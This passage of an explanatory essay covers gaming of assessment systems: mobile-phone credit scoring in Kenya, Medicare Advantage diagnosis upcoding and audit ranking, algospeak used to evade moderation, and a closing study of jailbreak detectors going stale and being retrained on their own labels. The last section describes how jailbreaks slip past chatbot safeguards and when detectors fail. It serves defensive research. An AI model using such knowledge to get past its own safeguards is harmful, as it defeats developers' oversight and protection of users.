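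The experiment also tested secrecy under unusually favorable conditions. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later faced a secret challenge about it. A real lender may use one model for months, while its customers share what they learn and a few of them study it as carefully as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards. The results from the secret challenges are therefore best read as estimates of how a lender's model performs before its rule leaks.

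This makes the strategy-robust rule attractive even to a lender that wants to keep its formula secret, because the rule performs about as well while the formula stays secret and better once applicants learn it. Whether the lender should publish the formula is harder to settle with these data. The most accurate result in the table comes from a strategy-robust rule kept secret, and publishing that rule adds about 42 cents to the typical error. But publishing it would also show applicants how the lender judged them, which they may need to know to challenge a mistake. The experiment helps estimate how much accuracy a lender would lose by publishing, but it did not measure how much this knowledge is worth.

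A lender could estimate part of the error added by disclosure before publishing anything. Using only data from the simple challenges, the researchers' model predicted that moving from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed strategy-robust one would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they observed.

### A forecast for the monitor

Measured costs let a monitor predict how gaming would move each feature, whereas monitors usually look for an explanation after seeing a shift. For the ordinary income rule, dividing each feature's weight by the cost of changing that feature gives a forecast that people would send about 11 fewer texts, make 1.3 more calls and receive 1.8 more texts per week. If all three features moved by about these amounts, gaming would be a plausible explanation. If calls moved much more than texts, the monitor would have reason to look for another cause, because texts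 are much easier to change.

The Kenyan data are too noisy to test such a forecast feature by feature. People who saw a formula for the income challenge sent 17.5 fewer texts and made 13.7 more calls, with standard errors of 11 and 13 respectively. The change in texts is close to the forecast and the change in calls is ten times the forecast, but neither can be distinguished from no change.

The total error of each rule gives a more precise test of the model. When people saw the formula, the model predicted a typical error of $4.02 for the strategy-robust rules, and the actual figure was $4.13. For the ordinary rules it predicted $7.78, but the actual figure was $4.64. The model was much better at ranking rules by how badly gaming would affect them than at predicting the size of the effect. Anyone monitoring for gaming who relied on the predicted amounts would have expected much more of it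 than took place, and might have taken the smaller effect as a sign that people were honest.

One reason may be that people responded less to deductions than to rewards, while the formula assumes that they respond equally to both. The data on deductions are sparse, but the difference matters for the income rules because both penalize texts. The forecast also depends heavily on how much people differ in their ability to game. When the researchers assumed no unexplained differences in this ability, their model ranked the disclosed rules no better than one that assumed no gaming. They first set the amount of variation by judgment and then checked it against the early results, so the model's success in ranking rules is not a fully independent test.

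The costs may not carry over to a real lender. Participants had a week to respond to each challenge and could earn at most about $10. With a larger loan at stake, or several months to prepare, people might find easier methods, share them or pay someone else to do the work. The participants were also volunteers from Nairobi who had agreed to let an app track them, and the analysis includes only the weeks when they accepted the challenge and uploaded their data. Such a sample is likely to miss people like the fraudster in the Bloomberg story.

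The experiment also measures how far a feature moves, but not whether the underlying quality moves with it. The researchers could treat every response as gaming because they had recorded each person's characteristics beforehand, and making more calls for a week does not raise anyone's income. A lender cannot assume that every response is gaming. Björkegren and colleagues mention a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed the hope of a larger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in their mobile accounts. An experiment with random rewards could show how much more people save when savings count toward a loan. A lender would also have to make the loans and follow the borrowers to learn whether the extra savings make them more likely to repay.

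## Diagnosis coding in US Medicare and finding who games most

The US government gets much of its information about how sick its Medicare patients are from the insurers it pays. It has no independent record of this, unlike the researchers in Nairobi, who knew each participant's income in advance.

Medicare is the public health insurance program mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. Members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. In 2025, 55% of eligible people were in private plans, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

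The government pays a private plan a fixed amount for each member, however much care that member uses. If the amount were the same for everyone, plans could profit by attracting healthy people and avoiding sick ones. The government therefore multiplies a base rate by a *risk score*, which predicts a member's costs from facts such as age and sex, and from the diagnoses the plan submitted for the previous year.

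MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. A plan would have received $6,726 for his age and other demographic facts, plus $1,284 for diabetes without complications, or $8,010 in total. If the plan also reported that he had vascular disease, it would have received another $3,620, for a total of $11,630.

Strictly, *upcoding* means reporting more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than a patient's condition justifies in order to be paid more. Researchers often use the word more loosely, for any extra diagnoses that private plans report compared with traditional Medicare. MedPAC calls this broader difference "coding intensity" and attributes it to fuller documentation as well as fraud. Researchers often cannot separate the two with the available data.

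A true diagnosis can also lead the government to overpay. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every condition, since their pay mostly depends on the procedures they perform. But the government uses their records to set the value of each diagnosis. If they record only half of vascular disease cases, the cost of treating the other half ends up in other parts of the formula, such as the amount for being an 80-year-old man. A plan that records every case collects both those larger amounts and the $3,620. Under the causal definition, a plan that searches old files for true diagnoses to raise its payments is gaming the formula, since its members are no more expensive to treat than before.

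### Heavier coding or sicker patients

If members of private plans have more diagnoses on record than other people, the plans may be coding more heavily, or sicker people may be joining them. The second explanation is a composition change, and it can produce exactly the same records. An early draft by the economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton had this problem as its title, *Upcoding or Selection?*

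The researchers solved this by looking at everyone on Medicare in a county, whichever kind of coverage they had. Suppose a county has 10,000 people on Medicare with an average risk score of 1.00, and 1,000 of them move to private plans. If both kinds of coverage record diagnoses in the same way, the county's average stays at 1.00, even if the sickest people moved. But if private plans produce scores 10% higher for the same people, and those who moved were of average health, the average rises to 1.01. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in coding by checking whether a county's average score rises as more residents join private plans.

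*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) found that members of private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. MedPAC summarizes the result as scores rising about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people enrolled and about 2% faster in the second. UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of $2 billion* (2015) reports that the highest scores came from insurers owned by physicians. This makes sense because insurers depend on doctors to record diagnoses, and doctors who own the insurer share the proceeds.

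The county method would mislead if people's health tended to worsen in the same places and years that private enrollment grew. That could happen somewhere by chance, but it is hard to see why it would happen generally.

Other researchers have looked for a comparison source, as Camacho and Conover did with household surveys in Colombia. MedPAC describes work by Oseran and colleagues (2025), who used lab results and medical records to see how common certain conditions really were. After they adjusted for age and sex, obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. Yet Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often. Diabetes, however, really was more common in private plans, so coding does not explain every extra diagnosis.

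Meyers and colleagues (2025) found that when primary care doctors joined practices owned by corporations, the risk scores of their patients in private plans rose by 25% within two years and by 35% within five. The patients did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. If the patients had become that much sicker, they would presumably have needed more treatment or more drugs.

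### What the extra diagnoses cost

MedPAC projects that in 2026 the government will pay private plans $76 billion more, or 14% more, than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. It attributes $22 billion of this to coding. A larger share, $57 billion, comes from *favorable selection*, which means that people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plans do anything to manage their care. (The two figures add up to slightly more than $76 billion because MedPAC estimates that spending would otherwise have been $3 billion lower in private plans.)

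To estimate the effect of coding, MedPAC assumes that two groups are equally sick on average if they have the same mix of age, sex, institutional status and eligibility for Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. It attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding, and projects a difference of 10% for 2026. The government cuts every private plan's scores by 5.9% to allow for this, which leaves them about 4% too high.

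The size of the problem is disputed. In *MedPAC – with a grain of salt*, a memo for the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by leaders of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. She reports that they put the difference at 1.5% to 2%, at most half of MedPAC's figure even after the cut. The group has an obvious interest in a low estimate, but CMS does not share that interest.

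MedPAC points out that several recent studies using other methods found slightly larger differences than it did. Those studies cover 2021 and earlier, before a major change to the formula, so they support MedPAC's approach more than its projection for 2026. New data can also change its estimates a good deal. Within a year, it lowered its estimate of the difference for 2025 from 16% to 12%.

### Two ways to change the formula

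The simplest response to inflated scores is to reduce them all by the same percentage, which CMS has done since 2010. As with Gamba and Hennessy's lender, this works only if everyone inflates equally, and insurers do not. Among the ten largest in 2024, coding ranged from about 8% below the level of traditional Medicare to about 20% above it. With a uniform cut, CMS therefore underpays insurers that code lightly and leaves those that code heavily with much of their gain.

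Competition makes this worse because plans can spend part of the extra money on benefits that attract members. MedPAC imagines three plans that cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. A plan with a risk score of 0.97 has $15 a month per member for extra benefits, while one that codes more heavily and scores 1.03 has $52. Even with the bonus for a top quality rating, a plan that scores 0.97 has only $49.

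The other response is to change how much each diagnosis is worth. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a new formula, known as V28, which removed or limited the diagnoses that private plans reported much more often than traditional Medicare did. Angina, for example, no longer counts. V28 also gives the same weight to diabetes without complications, with chronic complications and with acute complications. Plans had been reporting the uncomplicated form less often than traditional Medicare and the complicated forms far more often. With equal weights, plans gain nothing by upgrading a patient's diabetes diagnosis, but they are also no longer paid more for treating patients who really do have complications.

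Like the strategy-robust rules in Kenya, V28 puts less weight on what is easy to fake, as Geruso had urged regulators to do in 2015. It seems to have worked fairly well. MedPAC calculated scores for 2024 under both formulas and found that private plans' scores were about 18% too high under the old one and 9% under V28. The reduction was 23 percentage points for the insurers that had coded most heavily, while scores changed little for those that had coded below the level of traditional Medicare. But plans have had little time to adapt. When CMS removed some diagnoses from an earlier formula, coding grew faster in the first year of the change. MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly allow for a similar response.

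### Ranking insurers on the same patients

CMS also audits insurers by checking whether medical records support the diagnoses they report. Because these audits have been limited so far, it matters which insurers the auditors choose. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to rank insurers.

They call each insurer an agent. In their model, an agent whose patients have a true diagnosis rate of d* chooses to report a rate d that maximizes

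R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

Here R is the payout, and c is the cost of exaggerating, which includes the risk of a penalty. All agents have the same R and c, but each has its own λ, which measures its reluctance to game. An agent with a low λ treats the cost as small and exaggerates more.

Suppose that the payout is equal to the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The agent then exaggerates until the cost of going further equals the gain, which gives

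d = d* + 1/(2λ)

An agent with λ = 10 adds 5 percentage points to the true rate, and one with λ = 30 adds about 1.7. In Chang and colleagues' example, the first agent has fairly healthy patients and the second has sicker ones.

| Agent | True rate among its own patients | Rate it reports | Rate it would report if 12% of its patients were ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 (games more) | 5% | 10% | 17% |
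| λ = 30 (games less) | 12% | 13.7% | 13.7% |

An auditor who looked only at reported rates would investigate the wrong agent. The auditor also can't calculate λ, an agent's reluctance to game, from its reported rate. If an agent reports 10%, λ could be anything from 5, if all of those diagnoses are false, to infinity, if they are all true. For the agent that reports 13.7%, λ could be anything from about 3.7 upward, so ranking the agents by their lowest possible λ also puts them in the wrong order.

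The last column of the table suggests a better comparison. Chang and colleagues prove that if two agents had the same patients, the one with the lower λ would always report the higher rate. This holds for any formulas in which each extra diagnosis adds no more to the payout than the one before and exaggeration becomes more costly the further it goes. An auditor can therefore rank agents without knowing λ, the true rates or the cost of gaming.

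No two insurers cover the same person at the same time, so someone has to estimate what each would have reported for the other's patients. This is a standard problem in causal inference, where researchers estimate how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Here the insurer plays the role of the drug. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Train a model to predict whether a patient will have the diagnosis on record, given the patient's traits and insurer.
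2. Take the patients of two insurers and predict how many would have the diagnosis if the first insurer covered them all, then if the second did.
3. Count the insurer with the higher predicted rate as gaming more.
4. Repeat this for every pair and sort the insurers.

The ranking can survive some error in these estimates, because a mistake smaller than the real difference between two agents cannot reverse their order.

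### Simulated insurers and real states

Nobody has a list of the true worst offenders in Medicare, so Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data of 20 agents with 500 patients each. They varied how much the patients differed from one agent to another. When the differences were large, the agents least willing to game had the sickest patients, as in the example above. This is *confounding*, because high reported rates then reflect illness as well as gaming.

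Under strong confounding, an auditor who used the best causal method to choose seven agents would catch 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for an anomaly detector, which looks for records unlike their nearest neighbors, and 35% for choosing at random. Ranking agents by reported rate did worse than chance when confounding was at its strongest.

Anomaly detection is a common way to look for fraud, but it depends on false records being unusual. If most insurers add the same diagnosis to the files of ordinary 75-year-olds, each false record will resemble many others, and the detector will not flag them. It can also miss small changes to a record. In the simulation, diagnoses were rare enough that agents with more of them looked more unusual, so the detector tended to flag agents with high reported rates whether the cause was gaming or illness.

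Without confounding, high reported rates were a good sign of gaming, and the causal method lost its advantage. Averaged over every possible number of audits, it found 61% of the worst offenders, while the anomaly detector found 65%. Another causal method, DragonNet, found 76% without confounding and 70% under the strongest confounding. An auditor who does not know how much insurers' patients differ might therefore prefer DragonNet, although it was not the best method when confounding was strongest.

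The researchers designed these simulations to satisfy the method's assumptions. Their test on real data is much less informative. Claims from private insurers are not widely available, so they used a sample of 37,893 people with claims in traditional Medicare and treated each state as an agent. They ranked the states by how often patients with similar traits had a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare system.

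Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of for-profit ownership, which other researchers suspect encourages upcoding. But the correlations were weak, between 0.22 and 0.29, and only one of the five was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 104 statistics, we would expect about five to pass that threshold by chance even if none were related to the ranking.

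The data may also have contained little gaming for the ranking to find. Chang and colleagues argue that providers in traditional Medicare may add diagnoses to get extra payment, but Geruso and Layton use traditional Medicare as their baseline because, they say, diagnoses do not affect most payments there.

Counting cases of uncomplicated diabetes would also have been a poor way to rank private plans in those years, because a plan that recoded these patients as having complicated diabetes would have reported fewer uncomplicated cases and looked more honest than its rivals. An auditor would have to count all forms of diabetes and weight each by how much Medicare paid for it.

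### When a high rank does not mean gaming

The method works only if the data include every trait that affects both which insurer people choose and how sick they are. If a plan specializes in people with diabetes and the auditor knows only its members' age and sex, the plan will appear to be gaming heavily. MedPAC excludes special plans for people with chronic conditions from its own comparison of insurers.

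Adding each person's past diagnoses to the model would help, and Chang and colleagues did this in their study of states. But an insurer may have exaggerated those too. If it added false heart disease to its members' files last year, the model will predict more diagnoses for them this year, which helps hide any new gaming. Lab results would be safer, since they are harder to invent, but an auditor may not have them for everyone.

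The insurers must also cover some similar patients. If one covers only people in rural Montana and another only people in Miami, the model can only extrapolate how each would code the other's patients.

Even with perfect data on patients, the method counts every remaining difference between insurers as gaming. An insurer that screens its members carefully and finds real kidney disease that others miss will rank as a worse offender than one that neglects its members. The ranking also cannot distinguish an insurer that is eager to game from one that finds it easy, perhaps because it owns its doctors' practices.

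Treatment records can help separate good screening from gaming. A plan that looks for kidney disease in order to treat it should have records of the treatment. MedPAC looked for diagnoses that appeared in a plan's review of old medical charts, or in a health questionnaire and checkup, but in no other record of care that year. These accounted for about $34 billion of payments in 2023, roughly half of the total effect of coding. Some may have been true, since a stable condition does not always need treatment every year, but it is hard to argue that plans recorded them mainly to improve care.

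An audit of medical records checks only whether the patient's chart supports a diagnosis. A true diagnosis will pass even if the insurer found it by searching old charts for profitable conditions. Auditors could therefore investigate the insurer at the top of a correct ranking and find nothing illegal. Some insurer will also rank first when all of them game equally, because a ranking shows only how much they game relative to each other.

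Chang and colleagues warn that people could use such rankings to make accusations that are unfounded or meant to do harm, and that not everyone is equally able to respond. A large insurer can hire lawyers and statisticians to contest its rank, but a small clinic or an individual patient probably cannot. The researchers recommend first running the method alongside existing audits, where people can see its results but don't act on them.

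## Content moderation and the rewording of banned speech

Someone trying to get a message past a text filter can reword it in countless ways and invent new ones, whereas an insurer seeking a higher risk score has to choose from a fixed list of diagnoses.

Researchers first studied this contest in email. A spam filter learns from labeled messages which words are common in spam. Spammers then change their wording, and the filter starts to miss their messages. At the time, the only remedy was to keep rebuilding the filter by hand. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models filtering as a game and constructs the filter that does best against a spammer's best response. In tests on spam, this filter greatly outperformed an ordinary one.

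Their spammer knows exactly how the filter works, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called unrealistic. They asked how much an attacker could learn about a filter from outside. They also wrote down what a disguise costs:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the message the spammer would most like to send, x is the one he actually sends, and aᵢ is how much he loses by changing feature i by one unit. He wants the message that gets through with the smallest total loss.

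*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of spam classifiers that can detect when its own performance may be slipping and retrain itself, without anyone labeling new messages. The method doesn't have to identify why spam has changed, because nearly everyone who disguises spam is trying to beat the filter. On social media, people reword their posts for many reasons besides evading moderation.

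### What a disguise costs

Social media users often replace words they think a platform suppresses. Lorenz (2022), in *Internet 'algospeak' is changing our language in real time*, describes *algospeak* as code words and turns of phrase people use to keep moderation systems from removing their posts or showing them to fewer people. The best-known example is "unalive" for "dead" or "kill".

Algospeak is meant to hide a message from a machine while people can still read it, whereas most codes hide a message from other people. Its main drawback is that some readers won't understand it. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested this trade-off with 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. They disguised each sentence by seven methods at five strengths, which gave 700 versions, and had seven language models try to recover the original words and classify whether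 each statement was misinformation. Heavier disguise generally made both tasks harder.

Fillies and colleagues define a threshold beyond which most readers can no longer understand the reworded speech. Their readers were language models too, so the experiment can't show where that threshold lies for people. But the comedian Alex Pearlman ran into the same problem with a human audience. After TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, he began to call Epstein "the Island Man". He told BBC News, in *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), that much of his audience wouldn't know whom he meant.

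The threshold also depends on what readers already know. A close-knit group can understand reworded posts that would confuse strangers, so its members lose less by rewording than someone who wants to reach the general public.

### Restricted hashtags on Instagram

In 2012, after press reports about online communities that promote eating disorders, Instagram blocked searches for some of the hashtags these communities used and put warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied what happened next using about 2.5 million posts from these communities from 2011 to 2014. They searched the posts for spellings similar to 17 restricted tags, checked the matches by hand, and found an average of about 40 variants per tag.

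The respellings became more elaborate over time. Posts that used them received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), these posts also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the larger community did.

The researchers concluded that the restrictions had not worked and may have done harm. One reason they gave was that someone searching for a tag now found dozens of similar ones, and so had more of this material to look at. They proposed that Instagram let people search for the tags but first show them links to organizations that offer help, or suggest terms related to recovery in the search box.

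The study gives good evidence that users got around the restrictions, but weaker evidence that the restrictions made things worse. The least committed users may have given up when the obvious tags stopped working, leaving a group who already posted darker material and supported each other more. A count of surviving posts also can't show how many people never found the community because they didn't know the new spellings.

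*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) analyzed more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that newcomers drove the move to stranger spellings by adopting the most extreme variants as they joined. Newcomers who did so tended to stay longer.

Evasion alone does not easily explain spellings that drift further from the original than a filter requires. In theory, people make the easiest change that gets them past the filter and then stop, much as altered poverty scores in Colombia clustered just below the cutoff. The extra drift suggests another motive, and Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders. However, if Instagram kept restricting the simpler variants, users needed the stranger ones to keep evading the restrictions. Both explanations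 can be true, since a spelling that began as a way around a rule may survive as a sign of membership.

### Coded language on current platforms

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measured how common altered words were in the captions of 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80% of the channels had altered words at some point, and about 15% of the videos contained an altered word.

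Even so, words about killing, the topic with the highest rate of alteration, appeared in their ordinary form 94.5% of the time. The true rates of alteration are higher, because Zhao counted only one type, in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters. But film plots contain more violence than most videos, so other genres probably have fewer altered words.

Language models can now find much of this language, though far from all of it. In *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), two trained annotators read 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and marked every expression with a coded meaning. The researchers then asked three models to do the same, with and without a list of 11 general ways people conceal meaning. They repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps labeled by other researchers. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether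 a post contained coded language.

| Model | English posts, no list | English posts, with list | Chinese reviews, no list | Chinese reviews, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 54.9% | 62.9% |

A model that always answered "no code" would be right about 55% of the time in English and 51% in Chinese. Two older methods trained on labeled posts reached about 68% in English, so language models are a clear improvement. But they are better at detecting that a post contains code than at finding every coded expression in it. GPT-5.4 identified 48% of the coded expressions in the English posts without the list and 62% with it, but with the list, more of the expressions it flagged were not coded.

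These figures would look worse on a real platform, where coded language is probably rarer. About 45% of the English posts contained it, largely because Firoozfar and colleagues chose many of them for containing likely code words. Their results imply that GPT-5.4, with the list, caught about 77% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others, so most of its flags were correct. If only 1% of a platform's posts were coded, the model would correctly flag about 77 out of every 10,000 posts and wrongly flag about 990. Only about 7% of its flags would then be correct.

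Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using such a detector only to choose posts for further review. Even a correct flag shows only that someone has concealed a meaning, so the reviewer still has to find out what it is and whether it breaks a rule.

### Evasion or ordinary slang

People invent words even when no moderation rule prompts them to. "Unalive" spread from a children's Spider-Man cartoon to mental health communities on TikTok, according to WBUR (2026). Anyone monitoring the spread of a new word therefore needs to check whether a rule caused it.

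If a rule causes people to use a substitute, the substitute should become more common after the platform starts enforcing the rule. The Instagram study covers a period before and after the restrictions, and the respellings multiplied afterwards. Counting respellings of tags the platform did not restrict would also help. If those multiplied just as quickly, fashion would be a better explanation than the rule.

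A monitor can also check whether the substitute is rarer where the rule doesn't apply. Zhao's data allow a version of this check, because China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "first" or "most". A vice president of Douyin has said that the platform's own restrictions on wording cover only e-commerce, not ordinary users. Creators who follow the actual rules should therefore alter such words more often in videos that contain advertisements. Zhao compared 498 videos in which creators had inserted an advertisement with other videos that the same channels posted on the same days.

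| Topic of the word | Altered in videos with an advertisement | Altered in other videos from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute claims ("first", "most") | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Police | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Poison and drugs | 2.6% | 5.4% |

The first row fits the law, though the difference is small. The other two rows show the opposite pattern. Overall, altered words were less common in videos with advertisements, although Zhao had expected creators with more money at stake to be more careful. Creators who sell advertising may know the rules better and so alter fewer words that are permitted.

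This check is harder to do by comparing platforms, because creators often post the same video on several. Many of the altered captions in Zhao's data were probably written for Douyin and then copied to YouTube, so finding them on YouTube doesn't show that YouTube has a similar rule. Firoozfar and colleagues sampled two platforms that moderate posts differently, but they selected many posts for likely code words, so their data can't show where coded language is more common.

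A third check is whether the substitute appears in the same contexts as the original word. The Chinese videos are unusually good for this because creators altered the captions but not the soundtrack, so a viewer hears the ordinary word while reading the altered one. If the new form were just slang, we would expect creators to say it aloud too. This comparison works provided that creators believe the filter reads only text.

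In the Instagram study, posts with variant tags had darker content, which suggests that the variants were not simply standing in for the old tags. This is also difficult to check automatically. One method that Firoozfar and colleagues tried looks for words that usually appear in contexts similar to those of known code words. It classified only 51.5% of posts correctly, which is worse than always answering "no code".

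The last check is whether people drop the substitute when the platform lifts the rule. Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025 and then reversed the policy, so a researcher could compare how often people used coded political terms before and after the reversal. The Instagram, Chinese and English studies didn't follow users through the end of a rule.

If people dropped a code word soon after the rule ended, that would be strong evidence that the rule had kept it in use. Continued use would be harder to interpret, because people might keep using the word out of habit. Museum displays aren't filtered, but the linguist Adam Aleksic told The 21st Show, an Illinois public radio program, that a Seattle museum had written that the singer Kurt Cobain "unalived himself". He also said that schoolchildren use the word in essays on *Hamlet*. The New Inquiry's *Tiktok LLM* argues that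 people now often choose such euphemisms voluntarily, not because of TikTok's algorithm.

A code word gradually becomes weaker evidence of evasion as its use spreads. When only people with something to hide use "unalive", a monitor has reason to review any post that contains it. Once teenagers use the word in homework, a monitor can infer little about why a writer chose it.

### Rules that may not exist

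In the summer of 2025, thousands of people posted about a made-up music festival in Los Angeles as code for protests against immigration raids. Many believed that social media companies were hiding news of the protests. BBC News reports that Aleksic found no evidence of this. He thinks the code made the videos more popular because viewers enjoyed being in on the secret. People then saw that coded videos did better than plain ones and took this as proof that the platforms were suppressing the plain ones.

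Creators' mistaken beliefs about which words are suppressed are hard to correct from experience. A creator might test whether a word is suppressed by posting two similar videos, one with the word and one with a substitute, and comparing how many people watch each. But if the substitute itself attracts viewers, the video with the original word will do worse even if no filter exists.

Participants in the experiments on AI assessment also responded to rules they had imagined, but creators have more reason to suspect the platforms. YouTube, Meta and TikTok told BBC News that they have no lists of forbidden words. But in 2019 leaked documents showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+, and in 2023 the company admitted that employees could secretly make chosen videos go viral. Aleksic, who doubted that platforms hid the protests,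 told Reuters that TikTok does suppress the word "kill".

Creators in China can use commercial tools to check for risky words. Zhao restored the original words in a 5% sample of captions and ran the text through two of these tools. At least one tool flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, or 35.7%. The tools also flagged words that creators had left unchanged thousands of times. Douyin's vice president has dismissed some of the supposedly banned terms as rumors spread by unofficial guides.

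Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation matter more than what platforms moderate. The disagreement between creators and the tools suggests that many people are guessing. But the tools are not Douyin's filter, and their makers have a commercial reason to flag too many words. Without access to the real filter, an outside researcher can't tell how many of the altered words Douyin would have allowed.

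The platform can check whether users are avoiding a real penalty, because it knows which words its systems penalize. If a substitute is spreading for a word that carries no penalty, people are reacting to a rumor. Tightening the filter in response would introduce a penalty that users wrongly believed already existed.

### Avoiding wrongful removal

Some people reword their posts because a filter makes mistakes. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* describes a sexual health educator named Plumb who lost her TikTok account after the platform repeatedly flagged her videos. TikTok doesn't explicitly ban sex education, but she said it had taken down countless videos on "completely innocent topics". She started saying "seggs" instead of "sex".

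A filter may receive much the same input from Plumb as from someone evading a rule against harmful content, such as the anti-vaccine Facebook groups that, The Quint reports, renamed themselves after dinner parties. Both are gaming by the causal definition, because changing the words while keeping the message doesn't change whether a post breaks the rules. But Plumb's rewording prevents a wrong decision, as a borrowed credit history sometimes does for a reliable borrower with no record, while the anti-vaccine groups' rewording causes one.

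A platform can check whether a reworded post evades a rule by restoring the plain words and asking a careful reviewer whether the post would break the written rules. If it wouldn't, the user was avoiding a wrongful removal or acting on a rumor about moderation. This takes more work than blocking the code word, and it depends on the reviewer's judgment. The University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) points out that moderators have to interpret the rules, which leaves room for unequal treatment, and that years of research have found platforms suppressing the language of marginalized people. The test also assumes that the rule is justified. It would count a disabled user who got around TikTok's old instructions to moderators as an evader, even though those instructions were indefensible.

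If a platform only adds "seggs" to its filter, Plumb's videos will be at risk of removal again and she will need another word. If it instead stops removing lawful health videos, she and other educators will have less reason to write in code. Posts that still use code words would then be more likely to come from people with something to hide, so the words would be a more useful warning sign.

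## Jailbreak detectors tested against ten months of prompts

People also reword their prompts to get past chatbot safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to make a language model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Retraining a large model for each new jailbreak would be slow and expensive, so many companies also use a *jailbreak detector*, a separate and usually much smaller classifier that screens prompts.

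A detector's miss rate is the share of jailbreaks it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary prompts it flags. A company can make a detector stricter, which lowers the miss rate but raises the false positive rate.

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month of prompts and left it unchanged for the other nine, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Even a miss rate this low matters, because the same jailbreak text works with many different harmful requests, and other people can copy it once it gets through.

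False positives matter too, because jailbreaks are rare in ordinary use. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a publicly available chatbot. Among roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts, the researchers found 54 jailbreaks, or about 27 per 10,000. They read only the prompts that drew a harmful reply from a test model, so they may have missed some. For every 27 jailbreaks, a detector would flag about 100 ordinary prompts at a 1% false positive rate, or about 10 at a 0.1% rate.

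### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Paying people to label every new prompt would keep a detector current but cost far too much, so Piet and colleagues tried *self-training* instead. Each week, the current detector labeled the new prompts. The researchers treated those labels as correct, trained a new detector on everything collected so far, and used it for the following week. Nobody checked the labels after the first month.

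At a 0.1% false positive rate, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks on average over the test period. Self-training cut this to 0.3%, the same rate as weekly retraining on correct labels.

Self-training works only when attacks change slowly. For example, jailbreaks could be placed on a line according to their wording, with a detector recognizing any within 10 units of those it has already learned. If the wording moved by 3 units a week, a self-training detector would recognize each week's jailbreaks and extend its reach by training on them. A detector that never retrained would start to miss them in the fourth week, when they were 12 units away. But if the wording suddenly jumped by 15 units, the self-training detector would label all the new jailbreaks as ordinary prompts, and training on those labels would make it more confident in its mistake.

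The researchers found several ways to make self-training fail. The table shows miss rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels | Retrained weekly on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, starting with a month of human labels | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Main model, starting with a week of human labels | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Main model, training only a final layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
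| Smaller model | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

Every version kept up with the drift when given correct labels, so the new prompts contained enough information to learn from, and the problem in the last three rows was the labels. A detector that is poor at recognizing jailbreaks to begin with mislabels more of them and then learns from its own errors. The researchers repeated only the experiment in the top row, so the difference between 2.0% and 2.5% may be chance. The gaps of four or five percentage points between self-training and correct labels in the bottom two rows are harder to dismiss as chance.

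Waiting longer between updates also hurt the detector that started with a week of labels. At a 0.3% false positive rate, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly self-training and 4.4% with monthly self-training, barely better than the 4.5% it missed with no retraining. The detector that started with a month of labels did as well with monthly updates as with weekly ones, at least on the last month of data.

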